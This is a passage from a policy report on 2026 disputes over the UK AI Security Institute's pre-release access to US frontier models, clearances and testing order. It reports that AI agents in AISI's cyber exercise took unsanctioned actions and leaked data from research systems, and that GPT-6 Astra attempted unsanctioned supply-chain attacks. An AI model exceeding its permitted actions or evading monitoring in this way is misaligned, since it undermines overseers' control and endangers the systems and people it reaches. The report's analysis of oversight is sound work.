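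It is less clear which models AISI missed. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, but neither company confirmed it. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can use it like any other customer, but it still needs the developer's help to switch off the filters, and any problems it finds come too late to be fixed before launch.

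### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The report gives no official reason, but Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softer stance towards international work on AI safety. Two days earlier, however, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, so the administration was not loosening its control over the companies in general.

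Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it measures how long the restriction was public knowledge. The restriction may have lasted longer. A senior US official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model", and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI when it launched on 1 September. Counted from that date, the restriction lasted 40 days.

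The reversal allows companies to share their models but does not require it, and AISI has no legal power to compel them. Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network AISI has built. This shows that AISI can test OpenAI's recent models, but not that it had GPT-6.2 Astra before release. There seems to be no public confirmation that AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

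### AISI's own pause

AISI had separately stopped some of its testing for security reasons. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and traced this to the unsanctioned actions by AI agents in its cyber exercise. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 that AISI catalogued. Staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

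The incident was public by 5 August, when Muncaster (2026) reported it in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designed the tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work that week.

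| Period in 2026 | Reported US limit | AISI's highest-risk cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| June | Foreign nationals barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time | Not yet paused |
| 28 July to 31 August | None known to affect AISI | Stopped after the incident |
| 1 to 23 September | Mythos 5.1 open only to US organisations | Paused |
| 24 September to 1 October | Request to withhold new models public | Paused until about the end of this period |
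| 1 to 11 October | Request still reported to be in force | Most evaluation work possible again |
| After 11 October | Request reportedly dropped | Some security work still to finish |

The US restriction was reportedly reversed 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. For about the first 30 of those days, AISI could not have run its highest-risk cyber tests even with access to the model. The restriction was the only known obstacle to those tests for about the last ten days.

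AISI may have lost more time in biology, since Mythos 5.1 is also a life sciences model and the pause AISI described was for cyber tests. The pause did not stop all security research. On 28 September AISI published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain.

### Whether clearances played a part

US officials said the September request was meant to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The senior official also gave Politico a second reason, that the developers were "American companies". No published report appears to name clearances as a reason or to mention an exemption for cleared British staff in June or September.

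A clearance would not have addressed either concern. The chemist's developed vetting (DV) shows that Britain trusts her with secrets, but it does not give US agencies more time to fix flaws in their own networks. If they had mainly worried about individual testers leaking information, they could have asked Britain for security assurances for a few named people, as they do for classified visits. But the request reportedly applied to AISI as a whole.

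The June directive also restricted access by nationality, much as a NOFORN marking does for a document. A British tester with DV had the same status under it as one with only a baseline check, because both were foreign nationals.

AISI's July incident may have made US officials more cautious. Reuters linked the September request to concern about cyber risks after a series of incidents, although the official reasons reported in the press did not include AISI's incident. That incident was a failure of computer controls and monitoring, which more vetting of AISI's staff would not have prevented. AISI also noted that the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own.

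This is good evidence that a political decision can stop a test before anyone's clearance matters, but weak evidence about how much clearances slow the tests that go ahead. AISI never reached the point of sharing secret questions about Mythos 5.1 with CAISI, and no report says that the two institutes had planned a joint test of it. If they had, they might have found that the people they needed lacked clearances or that the questions were marked NOFORN.

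The institutes still published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, between the two sets of restrictions. A US limit on sharing American models did not prevent this. If such limits return, open-weight foreign models may be the easiest for the institutes to test together, even though they are not the most capable.

### Who should test first

The American case for testing new models first rests mainly on cyber risk. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. If US agencies can try it on their own networks before anyone else has it, they can fix the flaws it finds. Each extra group of testers adds some risk that details of those flaws will leak. AISI also tests versions with some of the filters off, which are more dangerous than the versions on sale. The US government can also reasonably expect to be the first to examine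 a powerful system built by an American company.

This is a better argument for keeping a model from a rival than from Britain. Testing by AISI does not make a model public, and British banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones. If US agencies fix a flaw in American systems without telling Britain, British systems remain exposed. The argument also hardly applies to biological risks, because software updates cannot protect people from a new virus.

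Britain wants early access because its people face a model's risks as soon as it is released, and because developers can still act on AISI's findings before then. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. A second team can also catch what the first one misses. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, which a developer would want to know before a launch. AISI published this finding 25 days after Astra's release, although it may have told OpenAI sooner.

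Britain is in a weak position because it has to ask for access as a favour. It does not control the companies, and its alliance with the United States was not enough to win an exemption in June. Its best argument is therefore that American users also benefit when AISI finds a fault in time.

Which government tests first matters less than how long the first one takes. If AISI has to wait while US agencies use the full 30 days in the executive order, and the company releases the model on day 31, AISI gets no time with it before the public does. If AISI can start on day 15, it has about two weeks, twice as long as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fixed head start of two weeks would therefore give US agencies time to begin repairs and still let AISI test before release. An open-ended wait for US agencies to finish would be much worse for AISI, because a company under pressure to release its next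 model is unlikely to delay the launch for a British test.

Biology testing could start sooner if a developer gave AISI the model on the first day with its cyber filters still on. The developer could then switch them off once the head start ended. AISI's testers are good at getting past filters, so US officials would have to trust them not to try. DV could help to establish that trust. The two governments could agree on a short list of cleared British testers who may use the model during those two weeks, at an American site if necessary. They would have to arrange any visits well in advance.
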